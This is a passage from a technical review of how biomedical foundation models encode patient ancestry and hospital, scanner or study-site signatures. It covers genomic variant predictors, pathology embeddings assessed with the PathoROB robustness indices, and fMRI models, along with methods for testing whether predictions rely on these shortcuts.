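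A person's genome differs from the reference at relatively few positions. *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* (Träuble, Stuart and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of around 20 million letters out of roughly three billion, or less than 1%. Averaging embeddings over a long stretch of sequence can hide these differences, so a probe on the averaged embeddings may miss ancestry that the model encodes at individual positions. A failed probe of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode ancestry.

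The clearest evidence of person-level ancestry in a learned representation comes from *HELICS* (2026), a model that generates synthetic human genomes and compresses each genome into a grid of numbers. The researchers measured the distances between the grids of 5,000 held-out people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and used them to draw a two-dimensional map. People with the same self-reported ancestry lay near one another. The map also showed smooth changes in the principal components of their genotypes, the directions along which the DNA in a sample varies most. The principal components are better evidence because they come from the DNA itself rather than the category a person chose. Maps of this kind can distort distances, and the researchers use theirs only as a qualitative illustration. A model needs to represent ancestry to generate realistic genomes, so the finding does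 not show a fault in the model.

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* trains a decoder to reconstruct the original DNA from the embeddings of DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and the Nucleotide Transformer, at 14 sequence lengths. This test could make an ancestry probe unnecessary, because where the decoder succeeds, anyone with the embedding can read the alleles and, with enough of them, estimate ancestry by the usual methods.

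*Advancing Human Population Genomics with DNA Foundation Models* describes using Evo 2 to score variants and haplotypes (sets of neighbouring variants inherited together) in data from UK Biobank, the Human Pangenome Project and a study of Alzheimer's disease. The work centres on *APOE*, whose ε4 form is the best-known common risk variant for Alzheimer's. The researchers report that genetic variation around the gene could explain why its activity and the risk attached to ε4 differ between ancestries. They started from a known difference between populations and used the model to look for local DNA that accounts for it, but did not test whether Evo 2 was using ancestry as a shortcut for disease.

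Phenformer, a model by Träuble and colleagues, predicts a person's disease risk directly from their genome. It takes up to 88 million letters of DNA, from windows around 512 genes, and passes them through a frozen network that predicts gene activity. Further layers use the result to estimate the risk of diseases such as psoriasis or type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained it on 150,076 people from UK Biobank. Combining it with standard genetic risk scores raised the average AUROC by up to 4.2% in a test population of mixed ancestry and up to 11.19% among people of non-European ancestry.

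The larger gain outside Europe is consistent with a model that has learned how DNA affects genes rather than just memorised markers that work in Europeans. But "non-European" covers several populations, and if a disease is more common in one of them, a model can raise its AUROC by recognising members of that population. The pooled figures cannot separate these explanations, but scores computed within each population could, if each had enough patients.

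There is no known published case in which interpretability revealed that a genomic foundation model was using a patient's ancestry to predict disease. This is little reassurance, because a study can show that ancestry organises a model's representations, or that the model performs well in several populations, without testing whether it uses ancestry in this way.

### Ancestry in the labels of single variants

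Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic have built a disease-related probe on Evo 2 that never receives a patient's genome. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes running Evo 2 on the reference sequence and again on the same sequence with one variant inserted, then taking the difference between the embeddings. The researchers record how the numbers in this difference vary together instead of averaging them along the sequence. This preserves information about features that occur in combination. A small classifier then predicts whether the variant causes disease.

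The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar. The abstract of the preprint, *EVEE*, gives the same score on 833,000. EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer, is a website that shows the predictions for all 4.2 million ClinVar variants and the probable effect of each variant on features such as splice sites. A language model turns these effects into a written explanation.

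EVEE's input contains no information about the patient, so it cannot use a patient's ancestry as a shortcut. Ancestry could still affect EVEE through the labels. Laboratories classify a variant partly by how common it is, and they normally treat a frequency above 5% in any reference population as sufficient evidence that it is harmless. But a variant that is common and harmless in a population the reference databases barely cover may look rare, and the laboratory may then leave it as a "variant of uncertain significance". Which variants get definite labels therefore depends on who was sequenced.

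The labels also reflect which genes laboratories chose to study. If most of the labelled variants in a gene cause disease, a probe can do well by recognising the gene and guessing its usual label. Researchers can check for this with control labels, assigning each gene a random label, then training the probe on some of that gene's variants and testing it on others. If the probe predicts the random labels, it can recognise genes. More commonly, researchers hold out whole genes, so that no gene appears in both the training and test sets.

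The type of DNA around a variant raises the same problem on a larger scale. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, evaluated large models of this sort and found that their scores were inflated because harmful variants are more prevalent in some genomic contexts than in others. Suppose that 90% of harmful variants but only 10% of harmless ones lie in regions that code for protein. A classifier that uses only whether a variant is in such a region ranks a harmful variant above a harmless one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18, so its AUROC is 0.90. It cannot tell which variants within a gene are harmful, which is what a doctor usually needs to know.

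Some of Goodfire's other results suggest that EVEE has learned more than this. Goodfire says that the probe beats existing methods across variant types and levels of evolutionary conservation. It also reports that the probe transfers to laboratory experiments on four genes, including *BRCA1*, in which researchers made many variants and measured their effects directly. The transfer result is probably the best evidence against an ancestry artefact, because those measurements do not depend on who came to a clinic. But the experiments cover only four genes, and in its announcement Goodfire does not report results by ancestry or allele frequency or say whether the main test held out whole genes.

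Goodfire did hold out genes in an earlier, smaller test of related probes, which used 9,841 missense variants from 60 genes. Missense variants swap one amino acid in a protein for another. The same method of combining features reached 0.9326, against 0.8820 for simple averaging. Two established predictors, AlphaMissense at 0.9629 and REVEL at 0.9486, beat every newly trained probe. REVEL may have had an unfair advantage. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of such tools, warns that predictors trained on clinical labels may have been trained on the same variants used to test them. This concern applies less to AlphaMissense, which was not trained on variants labelled harmful or harmless. The difference between 0.997 and 0.9326 does not measure the effect of holding out genes, because the smaller test used different variants, far fewer examples and partly a different model.

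*Challenges and disparities in the application of personalized genomic medicine*, published in 2016, long before EVEE, reported that variant predictors trained on clinical databases tended to flag different variants from predictors that did not use those databases. It suggested that the clinically trained predictors could inherit an ancestry-specific bias from their labels.

A much larger study had more favourable results. Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, used genetic data from 425,978 UK Biobank participants to examine predictors that clinics already use. AUROC differed significantly between Europeans and another ancestry group in virtually all of the 15 comparisons that pooled all variants, but in 5 of the 42 that included only variants of similar frequency.

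Predictors are more accurate on European data because they do better on very rare variants, and the European data contain more of these because far more Europeans have been sequenced. Suppose a predictor classifies 95% of very rare variants correctly and 80% of other variants, whatever the ancestry. If very rare variants make up 80% of the European test set and 40% of another group's, its accuracy will be 92% for Europeans and 86% for the other group. This gap comes entirely from the different proportions of very rare variants in the two test sets.

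Hoffing and colleagues report further evidence that does not depend on ClinVar's labels. People of African ancestry had an average of 161 rare missense variants in disease-linked genes, compared with 94 for people of European ancestry. Yet every group averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 variants per person with strong computational evidence of harm. A predictor that tended to mistake unfamiliar variants for harmful ones should have flagged many more in African genomes. Most of the extra variants were classed as harmless or indeterminate. The indeterminate results are still a disadvantage because they leave more patients of African ancestry without a clear answer.

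The study's evidence about accuracy is less decisive. It counted each labelled variant in every ancestry group where the variant had been seen, so the groups shared some data, which tends to make their scores look alike. Small groups and a strict correction for multiple tests make real differences harder to detect. If the labels are less reliable for some populations, a predictor can match them equally well in every group and still be wrong more often for some patients.

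The choice of labels affects the measured gap between ancestry groups. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* reports tests of 54 predictors on variants from African and European cohorts. With ClinVar's labels, the predictors detected 77% of harmful variants in the African cohort and 74% in the European one, a difference that could be due to chance. With labels from InterVar, software that applies clinical guidelines automatically, the same predictors detected 66% and 71%, a highly significant difference. If the African variants in the InterVar set were more common on average, the effect that Hoffing and colleagues describe could explain some of this gap.

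### Race in medical images

X-rays and images of tissue slides don't show a patient's alleles, so a probe that recovers race from them must use other information. The race label usually comes from a form or a health record, and it can correlate with many visible features, including age, body size and how advanced the disease was when the patient was scanned. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients and another mostly white patients, the probe can also succeed by recognising the hospital or its scanner. A fair test compares patients within one hospital, matched for age, sex and body size, and uses a small network trained directly on the pixels as the raw-input baseline.

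It is also harder to settle from images whether a diagnosis should depend on race, because the diagnosis may already take race into account. Kleman and colleagues discuss the debate over race-based reference ranges, which doctors have used to judge lung and kidney function. Under these ranges, the same lung measurement can count as normal for one patient and low for another. Suppose researchers train a model to predict "reduced lung function" from chest scans, with labels based on these ranges. The model will match the labels more often if it can detect the patient's race. It would then be using race to reproduce a rule that doctors applied when they wrote the labels.

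Unequal care also biases the labels used to train models. Kleman and colleagues note that biased measurements lead to fewer referrals and later diagnoses. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model trained on their records will learn to assign that group a lower risk for the same scan. This would raise the model's score when it is tested on patients from the same health system. Detecting the error requires labels that do not depend on the original referral, such as results from a follow-up examination that every patient receives.

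### How to test whether a prediction uses ancestry

Researchers can first measure how well ancestry predicts disease without the model by fitting a classifier to the principal components alone. In the worked example, this classifier would reach 0.80, so a foundation model that reaches 0.81 on the same people does only slightly better than ancestry alone.

Testing within one ancestry group removes that advantage only if the group is narrow enough. "European" was too broad for the autism classifier, which separated eastern from western Europeans. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* proposes treating ancestry as a continuum. The method places people in a space defined by the principal components and, for each patient, uses the people nearest to them. The same idea can serve as a test, by comparing each case only with nearby controls in that space.

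The AUROC within a group can miss a shortcut that multiplies everyone's odds of disease in that group by the same number. Suppose a disease is equally common in populations A and B, but a classifier combines sound genetic evidence with the recruitment pattern of the worked example, from which it has learned that the odds of disease are 4 to 1 in A and 1 to 4 in B. If one person from each population has variants that suggest even odds, the classifier gives the person from A an 80% chance of disease and the person from B a 20% chance. Within A, it has multiplied everyone's odds by the same number, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. To catch this error, researchers must also compare the scores of healthy people from A with those of healthy people from B, or check in each population whether the predicted risks match the actual rate of disease.

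If researchers match cases and controls for ancestry before training, learning the ancestry shortcut no longer improves a model's predictions. However, they must discard people who have no match, often from groups that are already scarce in the data. Matching for ancestry also does not remove batch effects, as the longevity study showed.

Comparisons within families are the strictest of these tests. For each stretch of DNA, a child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies, so full siblings draw from the same ancestral pool. Researchers take sibling pairs in which only one has the disease and count how often the model gives the affected sibling the higher score. A classifier that uses only the family's ancestry will be right about half the time. Siblings also usually share a home, a neighbourhood and access to the same doctors, so the test removes much of the social influence that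 comes with ancestry. In the autism study, this would have meant checking whether the affected children scored higher than their own siblings.

Family tests are also difficult to interpret because siblings resemble each other genetically, so even a sound score separates them less well than it separates strangers. About half of the ordinary genetic variation in a population lies within families. If the score is roughly bell-shaped and has a modest effect on risk, an AUROC of 0.70 among unrelated people should fall to about 0.65 between siblings. A much larger fall, such as to 0.52, would suggest a shortcut. The test also needs many suitable sibling pairs, which are rare for diseases that begin late in life. When the parents have mixed ancestry, siblings can inherit different ancestral segments at a given gene, so the test does not hold ancestry perfectly constant.

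These tests show whether performance or average scores depend on ancestry. To show that a particular part of the network is responsible, researchers have to change that part, using methods covered in later sections. Better benchmarks would also help. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues write that they know of no available benchmark designed specifically to evaluate population-based biases rigorously.

### Whether to remove ancestry from a model

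Researchers who find that a model encodes ancestry may want to remove it. *Improving genetic risk prediction across diverse population by disentangling ancestry representations* (2022) describes a network that compresses a person's genotype into two lists of numbers, one meant to hold information specific to the disease or trait and the other information specific to ancestry. A decoder must rebuild the genotype from both lists together, so information removed from the first can be kept in the second. This separation is attractive when most of the training data come from Europeans, or when recruitment has tied ancestry to the disease, because a predictor that sees only the first list should have less opportunity to learn recruitment patterns.

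Rosen-Zvi and colleagues take the opposite view of ancestry in general, warning that ignoring differences between subpopulations can produce errors and potentially discriminatory outcomes. Their example is warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors must adjust carefully. Genetic variants that explain the right dose well in Europeans explain much less of it in people of African descent, so an algorithm developed on Europeans can work badly for other patients. Removing ancestry from that algorithm would not add the missing variants and might make the failure harder to notice.

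Alzheimer's disease shows why the two aims conflict. According to *ApoE e2 and aging-related outcomes in 379,000 UK Biobank participants*, the ε4 form of *APOE* makes up about 13% of copies of the gene in people of European ancestry. Earlier studies estimated that the odds of Alzheimer's are about 3.2 times higher with one ε4 and one ε3 copy, and 14.9 times higher with two ε4 copies. Another variant in the gene, rs769449, is also associated with the disease. *Haplotype analysis of APOE intragenic SNPs* reports its frequency as 31.4% in Alzheimer's patients and 9.8% in controls from the same study. In general population samples, its frequency was 12.1% in Europeans, 8.4% in Asians and zero in Africans.

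A model that keeps this variant also keeps some information about ancestry. At a frequency of 12.1%, about 23% of Europeans should carry at least one copy. In a set with equal numbers of Europeans and Africans from those samples, every carrier is European, so a probe given only carrier status reaches an AUROC of 0.23 + 0.77/2, or about 0.61. Requiring that no probe beat 0.5 would therefore mean obscuring or deleting a variant that helps predict Alzheimer's. With thousands of such variants, the loss could be considerable.

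Even if rs769449 is preserved, it is not a good predictor for everyone. It does not change the protein and may largely be a marker for ε4, which also occurs in people of African ancestry. A model that relied on the marker would miss those carriers. The risk from ε4 itself also differs between populations. If *Advancing Human Population Genomics with DNA Foundation Models* is right that nearby variation explains this difference, a model that reads the surrounding DNA can use what a person inherited at that gene and does not need their overall ancestry. This supports keeping ancestry-linked variants more than it supports letting a model add a fixed amount of risk to everyone from one population.

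Kleman and colleagues describe how removing ancestry signal has gone wrong in a simpler setting, genetic risk scores. Geneticists often adjust these scores by modelling their average, and sometimes their spread, as a function of the principal components, then subtracting the part that ancestry predicts. For a score of skin pigmentation, which is highly heritable and differs strongly between populations, the standard adjustment removed every difference between groups. But they also warn against assuming that a difference in scores is real. Populations can differ in allele frequency at many causal sites without differing in average genetic risk, because some of the differences raise the trait and others lower it. In simulations of traits that evolved without selection, differences in allele frequency accounted for an average of 4.8% of the total genetic variation.

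*Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* uses ancestry to select the examples a model learns from, a middle course between removing ancestry information and letting the model use it without restriction. For each patient, it gathers examples from people of similar ancestry and gives them to a foundation model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, which uses them to predict the patient's outcome without changing its weights. Because these people are genetically similar, ancestry can do relatively little to separate the cases among them from the controls. The approach needs enough cases and controls of similar ancestry to each patient, and these will be hardest to find in the populations that earlier studies neglected.

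For models that receive DNA, there is a stronger case for preserving the variants than for erasing every trace of ancestry, because erasure also removes information about disease. This does not justify a predicted risk that rises with ancestry alone. Researchers who defend such a rise should be able to identify the variants behind it, as they can for some kidney disease and prostate cancer, and show that siblings who inherit different versions of those variants also differ in risk.

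## Probing models for hospital, scanner and study site

Ancestry can carry real information about disease, which is a reason to keep it in a model, but the shade of purple produced by a laboratory's stain carries none. Researchers have tested foundation models for traces of the hospital much more thoroughly than for ancestry, especially in pathology. The evidence there includes both probes and classifiers that label a tumour healthy because of the hospital that supplied it.

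### How a hospital marks its slides

Before a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, laboratory staff fix it, usually in formalin, to stop decay. They then embed it in wax, cut a very thin slice and stain it. The standard stain combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner photographs the finished slide, and researchers cut the image into small square patches. A typical pathology foundation model turns each patch into an embedding.

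Laboratories differ at every step of preparing and scanning slides. A thicker slice takes up more stain, for example, and scanners vary in colour and sharpness. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) lists fixation, processing, staining and scanner hardware as common causes of batch effects, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adds surgical technique. Some differences are easy to see. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from women with breast cancer, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026).

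Colour accounts for only part of the hospital signature in a model's embeddings. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the embeddings of nine models to identify where a patch came from. The probes distinguished the two Camelyon hospitals almost perfectly. After standard software adjusted every patch to a common colour scheme, they still scored above 97% for most models.

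The same study tested probes on lung slides from five hospitals and tissue suppliers. Most probes scored over 90% before the colour adjustment and over 80% after it. They could not succeed by recognising the cancer type or the patient, because all the slides showed the same type of lung cancer and the researchers kept each patient's patches together when they split the data. The probes might have gained a little from disease stage, which varied somewhat between the five sources.

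### Measuring hospital against biology

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared how well ten models encode the medical centre and the cancer type. It used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour data, covering five cancer types and five centres. Logistic regression identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%.

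Members of both groups then built a larger public benchmark, PathoROB, with about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) describes the benchmark. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of these researchers work, probes on 20 models identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

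Such scores are not very surprising, because the information is easy to extract from the pixels. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, as a control. A simple probe on its embeddings distinguished the two Camelyon hospitals with 91% accuracy.

It is more informative to compare how strongly hospital and biology organise an embedding. Each patch is a point in the space of embeddings, and its nearest neighbours are the patches that the model represents most similarly. De Jong and colleagues take the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and define a robustness index as

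R = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. A neighbour that shares both class and centre counts in both. If R is above 1, biology dominates.

PathoROB's measure has the same name but a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, since their closeness could have either cause:

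RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Here SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre, both summed over all patches. The index runs from 0, where hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does. It excludes neighbours from the same slide. For each model, the researchers find the number of neighbours whose vote best predicts the biological class. They then use the median of these numbers for all models.

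Suppose that a tumour patch from hospital 1 has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 6 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 0 |

Seven neighbours share its class and nine share its hospital, so R is 7/9, or about 0.78. PathoROB's index, RI, uses only the one tumour patch from hospital 2 and the three healthy patches from hospital 1, so it is 1/4, or 0.25. If we add 40 more tumour patches from hospital 1, R rises to 47/49, or about 0.96, while RI stays at 0.25. R exceeds 1 exactly when RI exceeds 0.5, so both measures identify the same influence as stronger. But when most neighbours share both properties, R can be close to 1 even if one influence is much stronger than the other.

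Neither index shows that a model represents biology well. A random arrangement of the patches used by de Jong and colleagues would give an R of about 1. On Camelyon, which has two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, random neighbours would give an RI of 0.5. PathoROB's oesophagus dataset has six tissue classes and three centres, so a random neighbour is more likely to match the centre than the class, and the expected RI is 2/7, or 0.29. An RI of 0.45 would therefore be worse than random on Camelyon but better than random on the oesophagus dataset.

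### Which models scored best

The table gives results for six models. The TCGA figures are from de Jong and colleagues, and the Camelyon figures are from Grisi and colleagues, who recalculated PathoROB's index for 20 models.

| Model | R (TCGA) | Cancer-type accuracy (TCGA) | Centre accuracy (TCGA) | RI (Camelyon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.02 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.01 |
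| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.11 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.52 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% | 0.75 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 0.81 |

UNI and Virchow2 have almost the same centre accuracy but very different indices. Logistic regression can identify the centre even if it affects the embedding only slightly, because it can put heavy weights on a few informative numbers. Nearest neighbours depend on the largest differences between embeddings, so the index shows whether the centre accounts for those differences. A nearest-neighbour probe for the centre gives much the same information as the index. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found that ranking the 20 models by this probe's accuracy almost exactly reversed their ranking by the index (a rank correlation of −0.95).

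Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models with an R above 1. PathoROB's own results were somewhat better. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of PathoROB, reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models and a rank correlation of 0.692 between robustness and amount of training data. BIFOLD adds that larger models with more diverse data and models that learn from images and text reports together did best.

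Scale is clearly not enough, though. Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, scored 0.01 on Camelyon in the recalculation by Grisi and colleagues. CONCH, an image-and-text model whose training used about 21,000 slides, scored 0.66. DINOv2-B, the model trained on photographs, scored 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Training on slides evidently taught many of them to represent tissue in a way that makes the hospital more prominent.

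The ranking also depends partly on how PathoROB counts neighbours. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues used 11 neighbours per patch, and for most patches all 11 shared both class and hospital, which left nothing to count. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so the models were in effect sitting different exams. The authors propose a margin that they can calculate for every patch:

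margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same class from another hospital, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. If these distances are 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is −0.2, and hospital dominates for that patch.

This changed the ranking little, but it exposed weaknesses that the averages had hidden. Virchow2 tied for the highest median margin on Camelyon, yet biology did not dominate for 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L.

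### From encoding the hospital to using it

De Jong and colleagues looked for the hospital's influence on the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier confused breast with colon cancer, they checked which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. All five hospitals had patches of both cancers, so by chance about one misleading neighbour in five should have come from the same hospital as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did, which means the classifier was largely matching patches by hospital.

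A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every part of an embedding, whereas a linear classifier could in principle give the hospital no weight. Kömen and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from healthy tissue on Camelyon. Every training set had 15,000 patches from each of two hospitals, and half of the 30,000 patches were tumour. Only the association between hospital and tumour varied. In the balanced version, tumour made up half of each hospital's patches. In the other versions, it made up 67%, 83% and 100% of one hospital's patches, and 33%, 17% and 0% of the other's.

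The test patches always reversed the pairing of hospital and diagnosis in the most extreme training set, so all the tumours came from the hospital that had supplied only healthy tissue for training. A classifier that had learned to use only the hospital would get every patch wrong. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training but fell below chance, in some cases to around 20%, when hospital and diagnosis coincided completely in the training data.

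That extreme case is a slightly unfair test, because nothing in the training data showed which of the two patterns mattered. But the drop was already substantial in the 83% version, where relying on the tissue gave more correct answers in training than relying on the hospital. Kömen and colleagues suggest that a classifier may use a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts better. Since the test patches stayed the same and only the training mix changed, the drop is good evidence that the classifiers used the hospital. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more robust than older ones, although probes found stronger hospital signatures in the newer models.

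PathoROB repeats this experiment with more datasets and a balanced test set. It measures the association between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. In the first section's example of two sequencing machines, V is 0.6. PathoROB then averages the relative loss of accuracy over all levels of V.

Grisi and colleagues object that very different failures can count equally in this average. A fall from 60% to 50% in a two-class test is a relative loss of 16.7%, and so is a fall from 95% to 79.2%, but the first classifier has lost all its accuracy above chance while the second has lost only about a third. They instead measure the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. Across their 20 models, a higher PathoROB index went with a smaller loss when the test patches came from hospitals in the training data, with rank correlations of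 0.86 to 0.92. The index is therefore a useful indication, before any classifier is trained, of how easily one will learn to rely on the hospital.

BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. Such an association can outweigh strong evidence of a tumour. Suppose the tissue alone suggests odds of 9 to 1 in favour of cancer, and the classifier multiplies these by the odds it has learned for the hospital. If the hospital supplied one malignant patch for every four healthy ones, the combined odds are 9 to 4, a 69% chance of cancer. If it supplied one for every 49, the odds are 9 to 49, and the chance falls to 16%.

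Changing the stain while keeping the tissue the same gives more direct evidence. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* simulated four staining conditions for 306 classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. A classifier's accuracy under the original stain was only weakly correlated (−0.28) with how much the simulated stains affected it. Developers therefore cannot assume that the most accurate classifier on ordinary test slides will also be robust to another laboratory's stain. Further training can make the embeddings less sensitive to stain and scanner differences, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports PathoROB indices of around 0.9 after such training.

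### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen over time. Diagnosing psychiatric conditions from fMRI is hard, and studies often pool scans from many sites to get enough participants. In the workshop paper *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two fMRI foundation models on three of these pooled collections. BrainLM takes as input the average activity of 424 brain regions, and SwiFT takes the full three-dimensional images. The collections were ADHD-200 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, ABIDE I for autism and FBIRN for schizophrenia.

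The researchers first used a test called PERMANOVA, which measures whether people with the same label have more similar embeddings than people with different labels. Its statistic is

F = [B / (g − 1)] / [W / (N − g)]

where B is the variation between groups, W is the variation within them, g is the number of groups and N is the number of people. If the labels are meaningless, F should be about 1. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, the test shuffles the labels many times and recalculates F.

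For BrainLM, the F statistic for site was 524 on ADHD-200, 442 on ABIDE I and 717 on FBIRN, compared with 26, 0.4 and 0.15 for diagnosis. SwiFT had a similar but weaker pattern on ADHD-200 and ABIDE I. On FBIRN, its values were 6.8 for site and 8.2 for diagnosis, which Tao and colleagues describe as more comparable. But these values understate the effect of site relative to diagnosis, because F divides the variation between groups by one less than the number of groups, which is 6 for FBIRN's seven sites and 1 for its two diagnoses. If the test used all 321 participants, site accounts for about 11% of the variation in SwiFT's embeddings and diagnosis for about 2.5%, while site accounts for 93% of the variation in BrainLM's.

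Tao and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict site and diagnosis. They did the same with functional connectivity, an older summary of how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions is correlated. The table gives their results with logistic regression. Its last column gives the accuracy of guessing the more common diagnosis at each person's site, calculated from the number of patients and controls there.

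| Dataset | Prediction | BrainLM | SwiFT | Connectivity | Site alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 (9 sites) | Site | 94% | 89% | 74% | – |
| | Diagnosis | 65% | 70% | 66% | 67% |
| ABIDE I (17 sites) | Site | 84% | 89% | 67% | – |
| | Diagnosis | 52% | 48% | 64% | 55% |
| FBIRN (7 sites) | Site | 55% | 44% | 34% | – |
| | Diagnosis | 48% | 65% | 74% | 52% |

BrainLM's diagnoses were never better than this guess. On ADHD-200, site alone helps predict diagnosis because two of the nine sites contributed only healthy controls, so an accuracy of 65% or 70% there is weak evidence that a model has detected the disorder. Patients and controls were spread more evenly across sites in ABIDE I and FBIRN. Both models were close to guessing on ABIDE I, and only SwiFT clearly beat guessing on FBIRN. The older connectivity measure did better than both models on those two datasets and encoded site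 less strongly on all three.

The researchers then deliberately created the worst case by taking healthy controls from one site and patients from another. Both models reached 97% to 100% accuracy in every test. Within a single site, where the models could rely only on the condition, accuracy was between 60% and 80%, so the diagnosis alone could not explain the near-perfect scores. Unlike Kömen and colleagues, the researchers did not test these classifiers on data with the sites swapped between patients and controls, which would have measured how far they depended on the site.

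ComBat, the batch-correction method from the first section, left behind site information that a linear probe alone would have missed. On ADHD-200, the accuracy of a linear probe (logistic regression) in identifying the site from BrainLM embeddings fell from 94% to 27%, about what one would get by always naming the largest site, but a non-linear classifier still identified the site 64% of the time. On ABIDE I, the non-linear classifier's accuracy rose from 61% to 67% after the correction.

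### When hospital and ancestry coincide

Site signatures can also come from differences between the participants at each site. Tao and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and found that the embeddings still clustered by site, but they did not adjust for ancestry. Two of the ADHD-200 sites that they compared most closely were in Beijing and Baltimore, which presumably differed in the children's ancestry and language, among other things, as well as in their scanners. Equipment also can't explain all of the clustering, because Beijing supplied three batches from identical scanners with identical settings, and one of them still formed a separate cluster.

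TCGA has the same difficulty. De Jong and colleagues studied five centres, including the Greater Poland Cancer Center, where nearly all patients are likely to be Polish. A model that recognises the centre's stain can therefore predict Polish ancestry even if the tissue shows no sign of it. Kömen and colleagues list patient demographics, along with stains and scanners, among the reasons slides differ between sources. Grisi and colleagues warn that predictions may reflect how a hospital prepared and scanned its slides, citing an earlier study of such signatures by Howard and colleagues (2021).

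Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, and population A makes up 90% of patients at one and 10% at the other. If an embedding reveals the hospital and nothing else about the patient, an ancestry probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.90. If a disease classifier adds one point to the score of everyone at the first hospital, the average score will be 0.8 points higher in population A than in the other population. An audit that compares only the two populations would report an ancestry bias, although the cause is a difference in how the hospitals stain their slides. Erasing what the probe found might also remove the hospital signal, or might leave enough of it for the classifier to use.

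Testing within a single hospital can distinguish the two explanations. The stain and scanner are roughly constant there, so if they explain the results, the ancestry probe should fall to 0.5 and the difference in scores should disappear. If the probe stays above 0.5 and the difference remains, the model is using something about the patients. Researchers can also scan the same slide on two machines, so that only the scanner differs.

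### Holding out whole hospitals

A random split does not reveal whether a model relies on the hospital, so researchers usually assign each hospital entirely to either the training set or the test set. In cross-validation, they train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. A rule such as "slides from Utrecht are healthy" then does not directly help the model classify the test slides. According to *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, many pathology studies still evaluate foundation models on data from a single institution, which makes this test impossible.

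A shortcut can survive testing on a held-out hospital if that hospital resembles one in the training data. Suppose specialist cancer centres everywhere use one make of scanner and screening clinics use another. A classifier that associates the first make with cancer will do well even at a specialist centre outside its training data. The autism classifier passed its independent validation in much the same way. Researchers should therefore hold out scanner types or staining protocols as well as hospitals.

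A shortcut that shifts everyone's score by the same amount does not change the AUROC at a single new hospital or within one ancestry group. Researchers therefore also need to check the error rates at the cut-off that doctors would use.

A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut, because the new hospital's slides may be harder to classify. Grisi and colleagues found that experiments like PathoROB's gave less consistent results at new hospitals. The rank correlation between their margin and the loss of accuracy on Camelyon was 0.88 at the training hospitals but 0.64 at new ones. As the association between hospital and diagnosis grew, MOOZY, a model that represents whole slides, lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy at the training hospitals but gained 4.8% at a new one. A balanced test set from the training hospitals is therefore better for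 detecting shortcuts, while testing at new hospitals is a better way to judge whether a classifier is ready for use elsewhere.

Small numbers of sites add to the uncertainty. ADHD-200 has nine sites, and two of them have only healthy controls, so AUROC cannot be computed when either is held out.

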